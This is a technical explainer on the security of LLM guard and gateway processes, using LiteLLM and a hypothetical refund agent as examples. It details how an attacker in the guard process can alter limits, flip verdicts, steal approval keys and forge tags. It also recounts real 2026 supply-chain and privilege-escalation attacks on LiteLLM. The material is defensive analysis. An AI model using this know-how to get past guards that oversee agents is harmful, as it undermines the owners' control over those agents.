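# Protecting the host and keys of an LLM guard: why a compromised proxy process defeats its own checks

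## What an LLM guard holds and what it relies on

An LLM guard is a program that inspects the traffic to or from a large language model (LLM), or between an AI agent and its tools, and allows, changes or blocks it. An agent is a program that calls a model in a loop, runs the tool calls the model outputs and feeds the results back to it. Companies use guards to keep confidential text from leaking, to catch prompt injection (instructions planted in a message or web page to divert the model from its task) and to stop an agent from taking actions its owner hasn't allowed. A guard's policy is the set of rules for what may pass.

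Many guards run inside a gateway, a proxy that forwards requests to several model providers so that applications need only one address and one key. The guard process is the running program, with its own memory. It runs on the host, which consists of the machine, its operating system and often a hypervisor that lets several operating systems share the machine. Each of the guard's verdicts depends on what the process holds and on the host.

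### Three places for a guard

The simplest place for a guard is in front of the model. LiteLLM, a widely deployed open-source gateway, lets operators run a check before, alongside or after the model call, according to its *Guardrails* page. A check that runs alongside the call saves time but can only block, because, according to LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail*, any edits it makes may come after the request has left.

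A guard can also sit between an agent and its tool servers, the programs that carry out the agent's actions. LiteLLM can check a tool call's arguments before the call runs and its result before the model reads it. It can also check tool descriptions, where a hostile server can hide instructions to the model. If a description fails the check, LiteLLM hides the tool and refuses calls to it, according to its *MCP Guardrails* (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools).

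The third place is in front of an agent's long-term memory, where one false entry can mislead the agent for many sessions. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, built a memory store that accepts an entry only if it has a valid signature from an approved kind of source. The software offers no way to sign the model's own narration or untrusted text from tools. In Maxwell's tests, the store accepted all 200 authorised entries and refused all 100 unauthorised ones. Half of the unauthorised entries were model narration and half carried forged keys, so the tests included no entries with stolen keys.

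### One refund, step by step

For example, a shop whose support agent can issue refunds might put one guard in front of both the model and the refund server. The guard authenticates the caller, runs a classifier to detect prompt injection, checks outgoing text against an index of confidential documents, and limits each refund to $200. It attaches an authentication tag, a short code computed with a secret key, to each refund call it approves. The refund server accepts any correctly tagged call without rechecking the amount.

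A customer writes that a $140 coffee machine arrived broken. The agent sends the guard the message and a caller key, which identifies the agent. The guard looks up the key and checks that the agent has not exceeded its rate limit. (LiteLLM queries its database only if the key is not in its cache, according to LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*.) The classifier reads the message and finds nothing wrong. The guard then adds the provider key, the secret that the model provider uses to decide whom to serve and bill, and forwards the request to the provider.

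The model's response contains a call for a $140 refund. The agent sends the call to the guard, which compares 140 with 200, tags the call and passes it to the refund server. The server verifies the tag and pays the refund. The model then drafts a reply to the customer. The guard checks the reply against the index, finds no confidential passage and lets it through. LiteLLM writes the log entry in the background after the response has gone out.

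The agent's connection to the guard and the guard's connection to the provider both use TLS (transport-layer security, the encryption behind https addresses). TLS protects data between the two endpoints of a connection, and the guard is an endpoint of both. It has to decrypt each request because a classifier can't work on encrypted text, and it then encrypts the request again for the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prompt, the response and every tool input and output therefore exist in plain text inside such a proxy while it handles the request. The paper adds that the agent cannot tell whether the proxy returned the provider's exact response or a substitute. LiteLLM offers encryption on both connections, which protects against someone tapping the network but doesn't protect the data inside the proxy.

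The checks are ordinary code. A custom check in LiteLLM is a Python class that the gateway loads. LiteLLM extracts the text, tool definitions and tool calls from the traffic, passes them to one method of the class and writes back whatever the method returns. The method blocks a call by raising an exception. Some checks send the text to an outside service to be judged, but code in the gateway still reads the answer and acts on it.

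### What the process holds

Besides the traffic itself, the refund guard's process holds or can fetch everything in this table.

| Holding | What it is for | In the refund example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider keys | Getting service from model providers, who bill the owner of the key | The key for the agent's model |
| Approval key | Marking a message or tool call as checked | The key behind the tags on refund calls |
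| Administrator secret | Changing policy, users and checks | The support team's master login |
| Database password and encryption key | Fetching stored settings and decrypting stored credentials | Access to the guard's own database |
| TLS private key | Proving the guard's identity to callers | The key for the guard's https address |
| Policy | Deciding which requests, responses and tool calls may pass | The $200 limit |
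| Indexes | Looking things up during a check | Fingerprints of confidential documents |
| Code and model files | Carrying out the checks | The injection classifier, the document matcher |
| Logs | Billing, fault-finding and later investigation | A record of each refund call and verdict |

LiteLLM's quickstart configuration passes the administrator secret (the "master key"), the encryption secret (the "salt key") and the database password to a single container. Its values are placeholders for local trials. For serious use, LiteLLM recommends a secret store or secret manager, which keeps secrets out of configuration files and source code. But if the store returns a secret to the process on request, the process still holds a copy.

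The master key logs administrators in. It also signs the administration website's session tokens, according to LiteLLM's *Rotating the Master Key*, and encrypts the stored credentials if the operator has set no salt key. These include credentials for model providers and tool servers. Encryption helps if someone steals a copy of the database, but much less against someone inside the process, because the process needs the decryption key to do its work. Callers' keys are better protected because LiteLLM stores only hashes of them.

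LiteLLM stores logged requests and responses, audit logs and cached prompts without encrypting them. A customer's complaint can therefore remain in plain text for months after the request, unless the operator turns that logging off. The gateway can also send inputs, outputs and errors to outside logging services, as described in LiteLLM's *Logging*.

### Tags and signatures

The approval key needs a closer look, because the refund server acts on nothing else. The usual kind of authentication tag is an HMAC (hash-based message authentication code). The guard and the refund server share a secret key *k*. For a refund call *m*, which contains the order number and the amount, the guard computes

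*t* = HMAC(*k*, *m*)

and sends *m* and *t* together. The refund server computes HMAC(*k*, *m*) for itself and pays if the result equals *t*. If someone changes the amount on the way, the two values no longer match. But the server needs *k* to do this, and anyone with *k* can also create tags. The shop now has two machines from which a thief could steal the power to approve refunds.

With digital signatures, the guard signs approvals with a private key and the refund server verifies them with a public key. The public key can't sign, so an attacker who breaks into the server doesn't get a key that can forge approvals. Maxwell's Epistemic Guard uses five separate key pairs for different sources of information instead of one shared secret. However, all five come from a single master seed, and anyone who obtains the seed can derive them all. Signatures also don't protect against a compromised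 guard, because the guard process in the refund example can approve any refund whether it uses a shared secret or a private key.

### What lies underneath

A process ordinarily cannot read another process's memory, but it can usually open the same files as any other process running under the same operating-system user. The kernel (the core of the operating system) checks which user a process runs under when the process tries to open a file. Maxwell therefore tells operators to run the guard under a dedicated user or in a container if they keep the signing key in a file on a machine that also runs untrusted code.

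The kernel keeps processes apart, but it can read and write the memory of any ordinary process. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes a Honeywell computer in which a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, while most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Processors now have finer mechanisms, but the kernel still has this access. Beneath the kernel there may be a hypervisor, which Anderson described as "an operating system for running an operating system". It can normally read the memory of every virtual machine it runs, except where the processor shields an enclave from it.

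The trusted computing base of a security claim is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. A component is "trusted" if the claim depends on it, whether or not anyone has confidence in it. Maxwell lists the trusted computing base of Epistemic Guard: the kernel, the program that runs the agent and calls the guard, the guard process with its signing key, the hashes of the guard's model files, and the file permissions on the memory store and the public key.

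One claim about the refund shop is that no refund above $200 goes out. The code that compares an amount with the limit may be only a dozen lines long, but it shares memory with the classifier, the document matcher and all the libraries they load. A bad enough flaw in any of these could let an attacker change the limit or copy the approval key. The base for this claim therefore includes all of them, along with the kernel, the hypervisor and the refund server.

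### Three requirements from 1972

Anderson wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to reckon with a malicious user who could program it. The study proposed a reference monitor: a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. An LLM guard does a similar job for prompts and tool calls. Anderson set three requirements for any such mechanism:

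- It must always be invoked, so that no request gets around it.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Guards have trouble meeting the requirement that they always be invoked. Maxwell concedes that Epistemic Guard handles all of an agent's tool traffic only if the agent has no other route, such as a command shell or a built-in web tool. A configuration mistake can also keep a check from running. If an operator sets a custom check in LiteLLM to a mode it doesn't support, the gateway logs an error and starts without the check.

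A full gateway is probably too large to analyze and test completely. Anderson judged an operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions too large for this. A program that translates between the interfaces of more than a hundred providers, and perhaps loads a neural network to detect injections, is unlikely to be any easier to verify.

The security of the guard process depends on the tamper-proof requirement. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, calls it self-evident, because if someone can alter the mechanism, nobody can vouch for what it does. Suppose the shop had met the other two requirements perfectly, so that every refund call goes through the guard and experts have verified every line of its code. An attacker who can change one number in the guard's memory, from 200 to 20,000, still gets a correct tag on a $15,000 refund. Keeping the guard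 small matters here mostly because each extra library is another possible way to tamper with it.

### Five levels of attacker

How much tampering a guard must withstand depends on how far the attacker has got. It is useful to distinguish five levels of control.

1. Reading the guard's memory. The attacker can copy what the process holds, for instance through a flaw that leaks memory or from a stray crash dump, but cannot change it.
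2. Holding the administrator account. The attacker can use the guard's own controls to change policy, users and checks.
3. Running code in the guard process. The attacker's instructions have the same memory and the same rights as the guard's.
4. Controlling the host. The attacker commands the kernel or the hypervisor, and through it every ordinary process on the machine.
5. Having physical access to the machine. The attacker can attach equipment to it, remove parts or tamper with the hardware.

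An attacker at one level can often reach another. Someone who reads the memory may find the administrator secret there, and an administrator may be able to run code. LiteLLM, for example, lets administrators register tool servers that the gateway starts as programs on its own machine. Obsidian Security, a firm that demonstrated a takeover of LiteLLM, therefore advises operators in *Breaking LiteLLM* (2026) to treat the administrator role as host-level access, which means levels 2 and 4 differ little on such a gateway.

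Designs differ in how much of this scale they cover. Maxwell defends against a misled agent and against tool servers that try to forge the guard's signatures, but not against a tool server that falsely reports success. Epistemic Guard also treats the guard process as trusted, so its design doesn't cover an attacker at any of the five levels. Xie and colleagues consider a much stronger attacker, a malicious operator who runs arbitrary code in the router process, reads and writes its databases and controls the host. They assume the processor's isolation holds and leave physical attacks on it out of scope.

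## Why control of the guard process defeats its checks

An attacker who runs code in the guard process doesn't have to fool any of the guard's checks. The argument for this is short:

- A verdict is a value that the guard process computes.
- Code in that process can change the value, the inputs to it, or what the process does next.
- Whoever relies on the guard receives only its output.
- So nobody who relies on the guard can tell a real approval from a forged one by examining what the guard sent.

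The argument holds for the refund guard, but each premise has exceptions. These are worth finding because a defence against a compromised guard has to make at least one premise false.

### Testing the premises

The $200 check produces a true or false value in the guard process's memory, and the next line of code reads it. An outside service's verdict ends up in the same memory, so an attacker who controls the process can change either value. Changing these values does not help the attacker if the party that acts on a request works out the verdict for itself. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes such a protocol for messages between agents. In its running example, one agent asks another for a $120 refund and claims that a person named alice approved refunds of up to $200 on that order. A separate service, the signer, keeps a log that the agents can't write to, and the receiving agent checks the claim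 against signed records from that log. Taking over the sending agent therefore isn't enough to make an unapproved refund look approved, but the check still depends on who controls the signer, because the signer supplies the records.

Code in a process can change anything the process can write to, which in an ordinary program is nearly everything. In Python, the language of LiteLLM's custom checks, one module can replace another module's functions while the program runs. The operating system can mark memory as read-only, but a process can normally have the kernel remove that protection from its own memory. An intruder who can change the policy can also defeat a self-check in which the guard hashes its code and policy every few minutes and stops if a hash has changed, because the result of the comparison is stored in the same memory. A self-check may still catch accidents, or an intruder with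 less than full control, such as someone who can overwrite only a few bytes.

The premise that others receive only the guard's output is stronger than it looks, although it has the most exceptions. Suppose the attacker makes the guard process tag a $5,000 refund call *m*. The refund server receives *m* and the tag *t* = HMAC(*k*, *m*). An honest guard with a limit of $10,000 would have sent the same *m* and *t*, so no test on those bytes can tell the two approvals apart.

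Replacing the tag with a digital signature doesn't help. In Ghosh's words, "a verifier checks that the signer signed, not that the signer was right". *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which a policy gateway approves a payment of 5,000 to a merchant identified by an alias. A second component, the adapter, translates the alias into a bank account. A compromised adapter substitutes the attacker's account and signs the result. The signature is valid, the operation is still an allowed payment, and a permit issued after the translation matches the attacker's version. Zheng and Yang propose requiring evidence for the translation from a directory that the adapter doesn't control.

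As that remedy shows, the premise fails when the recipient has information that didn't come from the guard. The refund server might hold the order record, which shows that the coffee machine cost $140. An accountant might notice $5,000 missing from the bank account. In Ghosh's protocol, receivers check for themselves that nobody has widened an approval while passing it on. To imitate a faulty signer, Ghosh signed 11 over-broad grants with the real key, and the receivers rejected all 11. This protects against a signer that makes mistakes, but someone who has stolen the key can sign a fresh approval in any person's name, leaving the receiver with nothing narrower to compare it with.

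### A $5,000 refund

Suppose the attacker, whose code now runs in the guard process, wants a $5,000 refund for the $140 coffee machine. The guard has five checks: the caller key, the rate limit, the injection classifier, the $200 refund limit and the search for confidential text in the reply. If the guard were uncompromised, only the $200 limit would block the refund. The agent's key is valid, one refund doesn't exceed the rate limit, the customer's message contains no injection, and the reply about a coffee machine contains no secrets.

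The attacker can defeat the $200 limit in several ways. They can raise the limit, which is an input to the comparison. They can change the comparison's result from false to true, or let it return false and have the process continue to the tagging step anyway. They can also let the guard approve a $140 refund and swap in the larger amount before tagging. An operator who later inspects the policy would find the limit still at $200 in every case but the first.

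The other four checks are no harder to get past. To verify a caller key, the guard hashes it and looks for the hash among the stored ones, so the attacker only has to make the lookup return "found". LiteLLM stores only hashes, which protects callers if someone copies the database, but each request still brings the caller's actual key into the process, where the attacker can read it. The rate limit compares a count with a ceiling, and the attacker can change either. Even if the injection classifier is a large neural network that works perfectly, the attacker can change its score after the network produces it. If the attacker makes the document search return an empty list of matches, the guard lets any reply through, including one that sends confidential documents out of the company.

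In practice the attacker could skip all five checks. The refund server relies on the tag alone, and the tag doesn't show how many checks ran before the guard created it. The attacker's code passes the $5,000 call to the function that creates tags, the server verifies the tag, and the shop pays. The guard can then log the call as a $140 refund that passed every check.

### What each attacker can read, change and use

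An attacker with less control over the guard process gains less. The table below applies to a guard that keeps its keys, policy and indexes in the memory of one ordinary process, as the refund guard does.

| Attacker | Traffic | Provider keys and approval key | Policy and indexes | Verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the guard's memory | Reads whatever is in memory at the time | Reads them and can then use them elsewhere | Reads what the process has loaded | Cannot change them |
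| Holds the administrator account | Reads what the guard logs, and may be able to turn on more logging | Uses them through the guard, perhaps without reading them | Reads and changes them | Changes them by changing the policy |
| Runs code in the process | Reads and changes it | Reads and uses them | Reads and changes them | Changes any of them |
| Controls the host | Reads and changes it | Reads and uses them, along with the keys of other ordinary processes on the machine | Reads and changes them | Changes any of them |
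| Has physical access | Depends on the hardware; at worst, reads and changes it | At worst, reads and uses them | At worst, reads and changes them | At worst, changes any of them |

An attacker who reads the guard's memory can copy *k* while the guard goes on working correctly. If the attacker sends the guard a call for $5,000, it still compares the amount with 200 and refuses. But the attacker can use *k* to compute a correct tag for that call on any machine, then send the tagged call straight to the refund server if the network allows it. A tag therefore no longer proves that the guard approved the call. A private signing key kept in the same memory has the same weakness.

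The theft also leaves little trace at the guard, because the forged call never passes through it. But it is easier to end than control of the process. Once the shop closes the leak and changes *k*, the stolen copy is useless. If an attacker's code is still running in the process, the attacker gets the new key as soon as the process loads it.

An attacker may be able to read a secret without exploiting a flaw in the guard's memory handling. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) finds that AI agents keep credentials in environment variables and configuration files. Every tool program that the agent starts inherits these credentials, and any other process under the same operating-system user can read them. A guard that stores its credentials this way exposes them too if it shares its user with other programs. A single leak can also expose more than one identity. In *MemLineage* (2026), the process that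 runs an agent holds signing keys for users, the agent and upstream tools, and the design assumes that those keys are kept safe.

An administrator may never see the approval key, but doesn't need it. If the administrator raises the limit to $10,000, the guard will run every check as written and tag a $5,000 refund by itself.

### A bound that depends on the key

Papers on guards often contain a proof that forgery is practically impossible. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, offers a clear example. The system protects an agent's long-term memory, and a trusted service tags each entry that arrives by the normal route:

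*t* = HMAC(*K*, content ‖ session ‖ time)

Here ‖ joins the values, and *K* is a secret key on the server. When the agent looks something up, it receives only entries with valid tags. Sharma considers an attacker who can write directly into the database, for instance through a misconfiguration, but doesn't know *K*. The probability that this attacker produces a valid tag is at most 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

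That figure is for a single attempt, and it assumes that HMAC outputs look random to anyone without the key. Even a trillion guesses a second for a century would raise the chance to only about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶. In Sharma's tests, untagged false entries misled the undefended agent in 93 to 100% of scenarios, and the tag check reduced this to zero.

With *K*, the attacker computes the tag and succeeds every time. If *q* is the probability that the attacker gets hold of *K*, the chance of a forgery is

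*q* + (1 − *q*) × 2⁻²⁵⁶

and for any realistic *q* this is simply *q*. If there is one chance in a thousand that the key leaks, there is one chance in a thousand of a forgery, and a longer tag wouldn't improve it. Sharma acknowledges that whoever compromises the signing oracle (a service that signs what it is sent) can forge tags. An attacker in that position may never see *K* at all.

SMSR has a second layer to defend against legitimate users who plant false entries, since those entries receive valid tags. It retrieves the 20 best-matching entries and has the model answer five times, each time from five of those entries drawn at random. A judge model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label decides which answer the user gets. If one of the 20 entries is false, each draw includes it with probability 1/4, and at least three of the five draws include it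 with probability 10.4%, which is the proven upper bound on the attacker's success rate. Sharma measured 8.0% over 450 trials.

The ceiling rises quickly with the number of false entries, to 40.2% for two and 68.4% for three, and is close to 100% once half of the retrieved entries are false. Sharma expects write quotas and duplicate detection to keep the number small for ordinary users. But someone who has *K* and direct access to the database can avoid the quotas and add as many entries as they like, so I think the second layer gives no protection against that attacker.

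In *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026) similarly bound the risk to signed tool requests by adding three probabilities: that an attacker forges a signature, gets an expired request accepted, or tampers with a request or the log unnoticed. They leave out theft of the signing key because they assume that a hardware security module (a device that uses a key without releasing it) keeps the key out of the attacker's reach.

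Test results can rest on the same kind of assumption. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) put a monitor outside the model. It rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records in trials where the attacker held no keys. Zheng and Yang's system let no harmful action through in 2,560 simulated attacks, but their adversary could not modify the code that verifies actions. Neither result applies to a guard that an attacker controls. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) describe a screen for genome-editing plans that keeps its default HMAC key in its own process, and they claim only that a tag rules out changes by someone without access to that process.

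### Five checks in one process

Companies stack checks in the hope that a request which slips past one will be stopped by another. Suppose five checks each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their misses are independent. All five miss the same request with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Now put them in one process, and suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker controls the process when the request arrives. In that case all five fail together, so the probability that they all fail is

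0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01001

This is about 1 in 100, roughly 1,000 times the earlier figure. The 1% is illustrative, not an estimate for any real gateway. Even at 0.1%, the stack would fail about 100 times as often as the independent calculation suggests, and the shared process remains the larger risk until its probability of compromise drops below about 1 in 100,000. With the 1% figure, a sixth check would cut the chance of all the checks failing independently to 1 in a million but leave the total at about 1 in 100.

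Reliability engineers call this a common cause failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency's manual *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) defines it as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. Most of the nuclear safety assessments completed shortly before the manual appeared had found that such failures contributed significantly to the risk of core damage. For a first rough calculation, the manual suggests a beta factor of 0.1 as a presumably cautious value. The beta factor is the probability, given that one component has failed, that a common cause has disabled the others too. Multiplying a 10% miss rate by 0.1 happens to give the same 1%. Unlike a pump failure, however, an attack is deliberate. An attacker who has got into the guard will send the $5,000 call at exactly that moment, so an average over all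 requests understates the danger for the ones that matter most.

Even without an intruder, the assumption that checks fail independently needs testing. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran a set of fixed rules and several language-model judges on 560 agent actions that a guard should block. The rules missed 13.4% and one of the judges missed 10.5%. 1.3% of the actions got past both, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independence predicts 1.1%, but 5.2% got past both, so adding the second judge only halved the misses.

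Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would let through the same share of bad actions. Pairs of judges counted as 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules plus a judge counted as 1.8 to 2.1. By that measure, if the process has a 1% chance of being compromised, the five checks count as about two layers. Yang didn't test an attacker who adapted to the checks, and the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection they weren't written for, so real stacks may do worse.

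The calculation also overstates how well the refund guard works, because it gives each of the five checks a chance of catching any harmful request, when only one of the shop's checks looks at the amount.

### If the host is lost anyway

Like any program, the guard depends on the machine it runs on, and whoever controls the host can replace the guard's files, read its database and copy its keys. A designer might argue that nothing in the guard can limit this damage, so a compromised host is out of scope and the work should go into preventing prompt injection, which any customer can attempt.

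Published designs often draw such a line. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) states that its system does not survive compromise of its gateway or of the executor, the component that carries out actions. Jamshidi and colleagues exclude insiders, fully compromised runtimes, malicious verification servers and extraction of keys from the hardware module. Stating such exclusions is honest, since a security claim has to name its trusted computing base. But the objection is about the host, and the exclusions usually cover much more. A design that trusts the guard process also excludes an attacker who finds a crash dump or guesses the administrator's password without controlling the host. Jamshidi and colleagues also list measures against the attackers they exclude, including independent monitoring and splitting a signing key between several parties, so they evidently don't regard every such loss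 as inevitable.

What the shop can protect depends on how much access the attacker has. If the attacker can only read the guard's memory, the shop can protect the approval key by keeping it somewhere else. The conversations passing through the guard are much harder to protect, because the guard has to read them. If the attacker has the administrator account, the shop can't rely on the guard's limit, but a second limit in the refund server would hold as long as the guard's administrators can't change it.

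The shop can limit the damage from an attacker's code in the guard process by dividing the work. According to Ma and Schmid, an attacker who compromises SecureClaw's data store can read protected text and may be able to tamper with references to it, while compromising the executor removes all control over actions. They designed SecureClaw's main guarantees to hold even when an attacker controls the program that runs the agent. *AID-Guard* (2026) divides authority in a similar way. Each permission needs a matching database entry as well as a signature, so forging the signature is not enough, but an attacker who controls the database defeats the protection. Zheng and Yang make the same distinction for keys. A stolen root key defeats every guarantee that depends on it, while a thief with the key of one processing stage can impersonate that stage but must still pass the other checks.

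Even an attacker who controls the host doesn't necessarily control everything on it. *Airlock* (2026), a system for confining agents, assumes that the host's operating system and hypervisor may be malicious and may cooperate with the agent. It enforces policy inside a virtual machine that doesn't rely on the host for its isolation. The kernel, policy engines and audit service in that virtual machine must still be uncompromised, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the policy engine has again compromised the guard. The objection is hardest to answer when the attacker has physical access, which even Xie and colleagues exclude.

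Full control of the guard also doesn't give the attacker full control of outside systems. The attacker can't erase log entries that an outside service has already received, unless the guard's credentials allow deletion there. They also can't keep using an approval key that the refund server has stopped accepting. Ghosh advises receivers to remove a leaked key and treat whatever they accepted since the leak as unverified.

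A limit enforced by the refund server would also hold, but the attacker could still issue refunds up to that limit. In Leong's trials, a party with a valid but restricted token got files deleted within the token's scope in 31 of 42 attempts. If the refund server refuses anything above $200 or above the price of the order, the attacker can't get $5,000 for a $140 coffee machine. They would need at least 25 refunds to reach that amount, each against a real order, and all of them would appear on the shop's bank statement.

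## How attackers have reached guard and gateway processes

Most of the public evidence from 2026 concerns LiteLLM. In March, an attacker published poisoned copies of the program. Between May and September, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed three LiteLLM flaws that attackers were already using, and researchers found several more ways to break in. These attacks relied on a stolen publishing credential, missing permission checks and login code that accepted callers it should have refused. These are old problems in web software, and none of the attacks had to fool a classifier or a model.

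### A poisoned release

Many operators install LiteLLM from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, an attacker uploaded a malicious version, 1.82.7, and soon afterwards another, 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker uploaded both directly to PyPI without changing the project's public source code, so reviewing that code would not have revealed the attack.

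The company's own account, *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), traces the theft of the publishing credential to Trivy, a tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM hadn't pinned Trivy to a fixed version, and its build system ran a compromised copy. Every build step shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The scanner didn't need those credentials but could read them. The refund guard's approval key is exposed to much the same risk.

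In LiteLLM version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file that runs the gateway server. Version 1.82.8 also had it in a second file. Because of that file, installing the package was enough to trigger the code, even if no program ever imported LiteLLM (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, reproduces the advisory from Python's database of vulnerable packages. According to the advisory, the backdoor searched files and environment variables for SSH keys, Git and Docker credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database settings, shell histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It also requested access tokens from the cloud provider's metadata servers and tried to fetch secrets from AWS Secrets Manager. Secret stores like this one release a secret to a caller that proves it is running on the right machine or under the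 right account, and malware inside the guard process can usually prove both.

To keep the attacker's access, the code then installed a background service called "System Telemetry Service" on the host, which contacted an outside server for further instructions. If the host belonged to a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run containers together), the code also started a new container group there. An attack that began with code in one process (level 3) could therefore take control of the host (level 4) if the process had enough rights, and uninstalling LiteLLM wouldn't have removed the attacker's access.

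Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image pins the exact version of each package it installs. Customers of the company's hosted service and people who installed from the source code were also safe. The people at risk had installed from PyPI without naming a version, or used an agent framework or another tool that installed LiteLLM as a dependency. If the refund shop had rebuilt its own container that morning with an unpinned install, the attacker would have received the provider keys, the master key and the database password, along with the approval key if the shop kept it in an environment variable.

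LiteLLM replaced the affected credentials and, on 30 March, released a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt pipeline that ran its stages in isolated environments. It also began signing its container images. However, the release pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version on 21 October (LiteLLM, 2026).

### Forty minutes or several hours

Accounts of the March attack disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, which would end at roughly 11:20 UTC, but it also warns that anyone who installed or upgraded between 10:39 and 16:00, a window of more than five hours, may be affected. Willison wrote on the day that the versions were available for "just a few hours".

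LiteLLM's shorter figure ends when PyPI quarantined the package, after about 40 minutes, and its longer one ends at 16:00, by which time LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the malicious versions. A quarantine stops new downloads from PyPI, so 40 minutes is the better figure for how long the public could get the malware there. The longer window makes sense for an investigation, because a company's own mirror or cache may keep serving a package that PyPI has withdrawn. By default, the scanning scripts on LiteLLM's page search a window that ends at 12:44, so an operator has to change that setting to cover the rest. A company that installed one of the versions could still be harmed after either window ended, since a stolen key works until someone revokes it.

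The attack also disrupted the warnings. FutureSearch, the company that first alerted PyPI, noted at 13:03 UTC in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the project owner's account had closed the public bug report as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attacker had very likely taken over the maintainer's accounts. Operators who checked the project's own page for advice at that point would have found little they could trust.

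### From an ordinary account to code on the server

Obsidian Security demonstrated an attack on LiteLLM that, unlike a poisoned release, requires an account on the gateway. It starts from the least privileged account LiteLLM gives a regular user and combines three flaws, each with a CVE number (the public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability).

The first flaw (CVE-2026-47101) concerned the keys that users create for themselves. A key can carry a list of the gateway functions it may call, which LiteLLM intended as a restriction. But when a user's role didn't permit a function, the code still allowed the call if the function was on the key's list. Nothing checked what users had put in the list, so they could grant themselves access.

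The second flaw (CVE-2026-47102) let users edit their own account record, including the field that holds their role, so a user could become an administrator.

The third (CVE-2026-40217) was in LiteLLM's feature for custom checks. The gateway ran an administrator's Python code in a sandbox, but that code could still call Python's built-in functions, including the ones that open files and load other modules. An attacker could therefore use the feature to run code in the process that carries out all the other checks. Another firm, X41 D-Sec, had independently found that hostile code could also get past the filter on the page for testing custom checks.

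Obsidian rated the whole chain 9.9 out of 10 for severity. An attacker who completed it could read the master key and the database password, decrypt the stored provider keys, and install their own check to run on every request. They could also use the compromised gateway to mislead a downstream safety check, because that check judges whatever the gateway passes to it.

Obsidian reported the flaws on 19 February. Five days later, LiteLLM merged a first patch that limited custom checks to administrators. Until that patch was released in version 1.82.0, an ordinary user could go straight from the first flaw to running code. Afterwards, they had to become an administrator first. The key restriction took longest to fix because several functions wrote the same unchecked field, and the developers had to find each one. In April, LiteLLM replaced the filter on custom code with a restricted version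 of Python.

Version 1.83.14 was the first to contain every fix. Obsidian dates it to 25 April, but The Hacker News (2026) notes that GitHub lists it under 2 May. With either date, an operator who installed each stable release the day it came out was exposed to at least part of the chain for more than nine weeks after the report.

According to Obsidian, each layer was written as if an earlier one had already done the checking. The code that edited account records relied on the code that controlled access to it, which relied on the list in the key.

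### Flaws that attackers used

CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that it has evidence attackers have exploited, and sets US federal agencies a deadline for dealing with each. It added LiteLLM vulnerabilities to the catalogue three times in four months.

The first entry, CVE-2026-42208, was an SQL injection, a flaw that lets a caller's text become part of a database command. It was in the code that looks up a caller's key. That code runs before the gateway accepts the caller, so an attacker didn't need a valid key. Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (2026) reports that attackers were using the flaw by the end of April, days after it became public. CISA added it to the catalogue on 8 May and gave agencies three days to address it, according to Thrunt's *BerriAI LiteLLM SQL Injection Vulnerability* (2026), a copy of the catalogue entry.

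The flaw let an attacker read the gateway's database and perhaps change it. An attacker who could only read it would get any logged conversations, but the keys stored there would still be encrypted or hashed. Write access is more dangerous because the database also holds users and settings, and an attacker who can change those gains much of an administrator's control without logging in.

On 8 June, CISA (2026) added CVE-2026-42271. The gateway let users test a connection to a tool server before saving it, and the test accepted a command for starting the server, so anyone with an account could run commands on the host, according to The Hacker News (2026). This single flaw gave an attacker roughly what Obsidian's chain of three flaws did. It affected versions from 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7.

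The third entry, CVE-2026-59822, is a flaw in which a check fails open. If a caller to the gateway's tool interface presented an invalid key, the code could fall back on another login method and continue with an empty identity instead of refusing the call. OSV's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), a record in a public vulnerability database, states that this let callers reach tools without a valid key in all versions before 1.84.0. OSV dates the disclosure to 8 July, and eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* dates CISA's listing to 2 September. An operator who followed disclosures therefore had eight weeks to upgrade before the listing confirmed attacks.

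At the refund shop, this flaw would have removed the caller key, the first of the guard's five checks. The other four might still have run, depending on the shop's setup. If they had, a stranger on the internet could have requested refunds of no more than $200 each.

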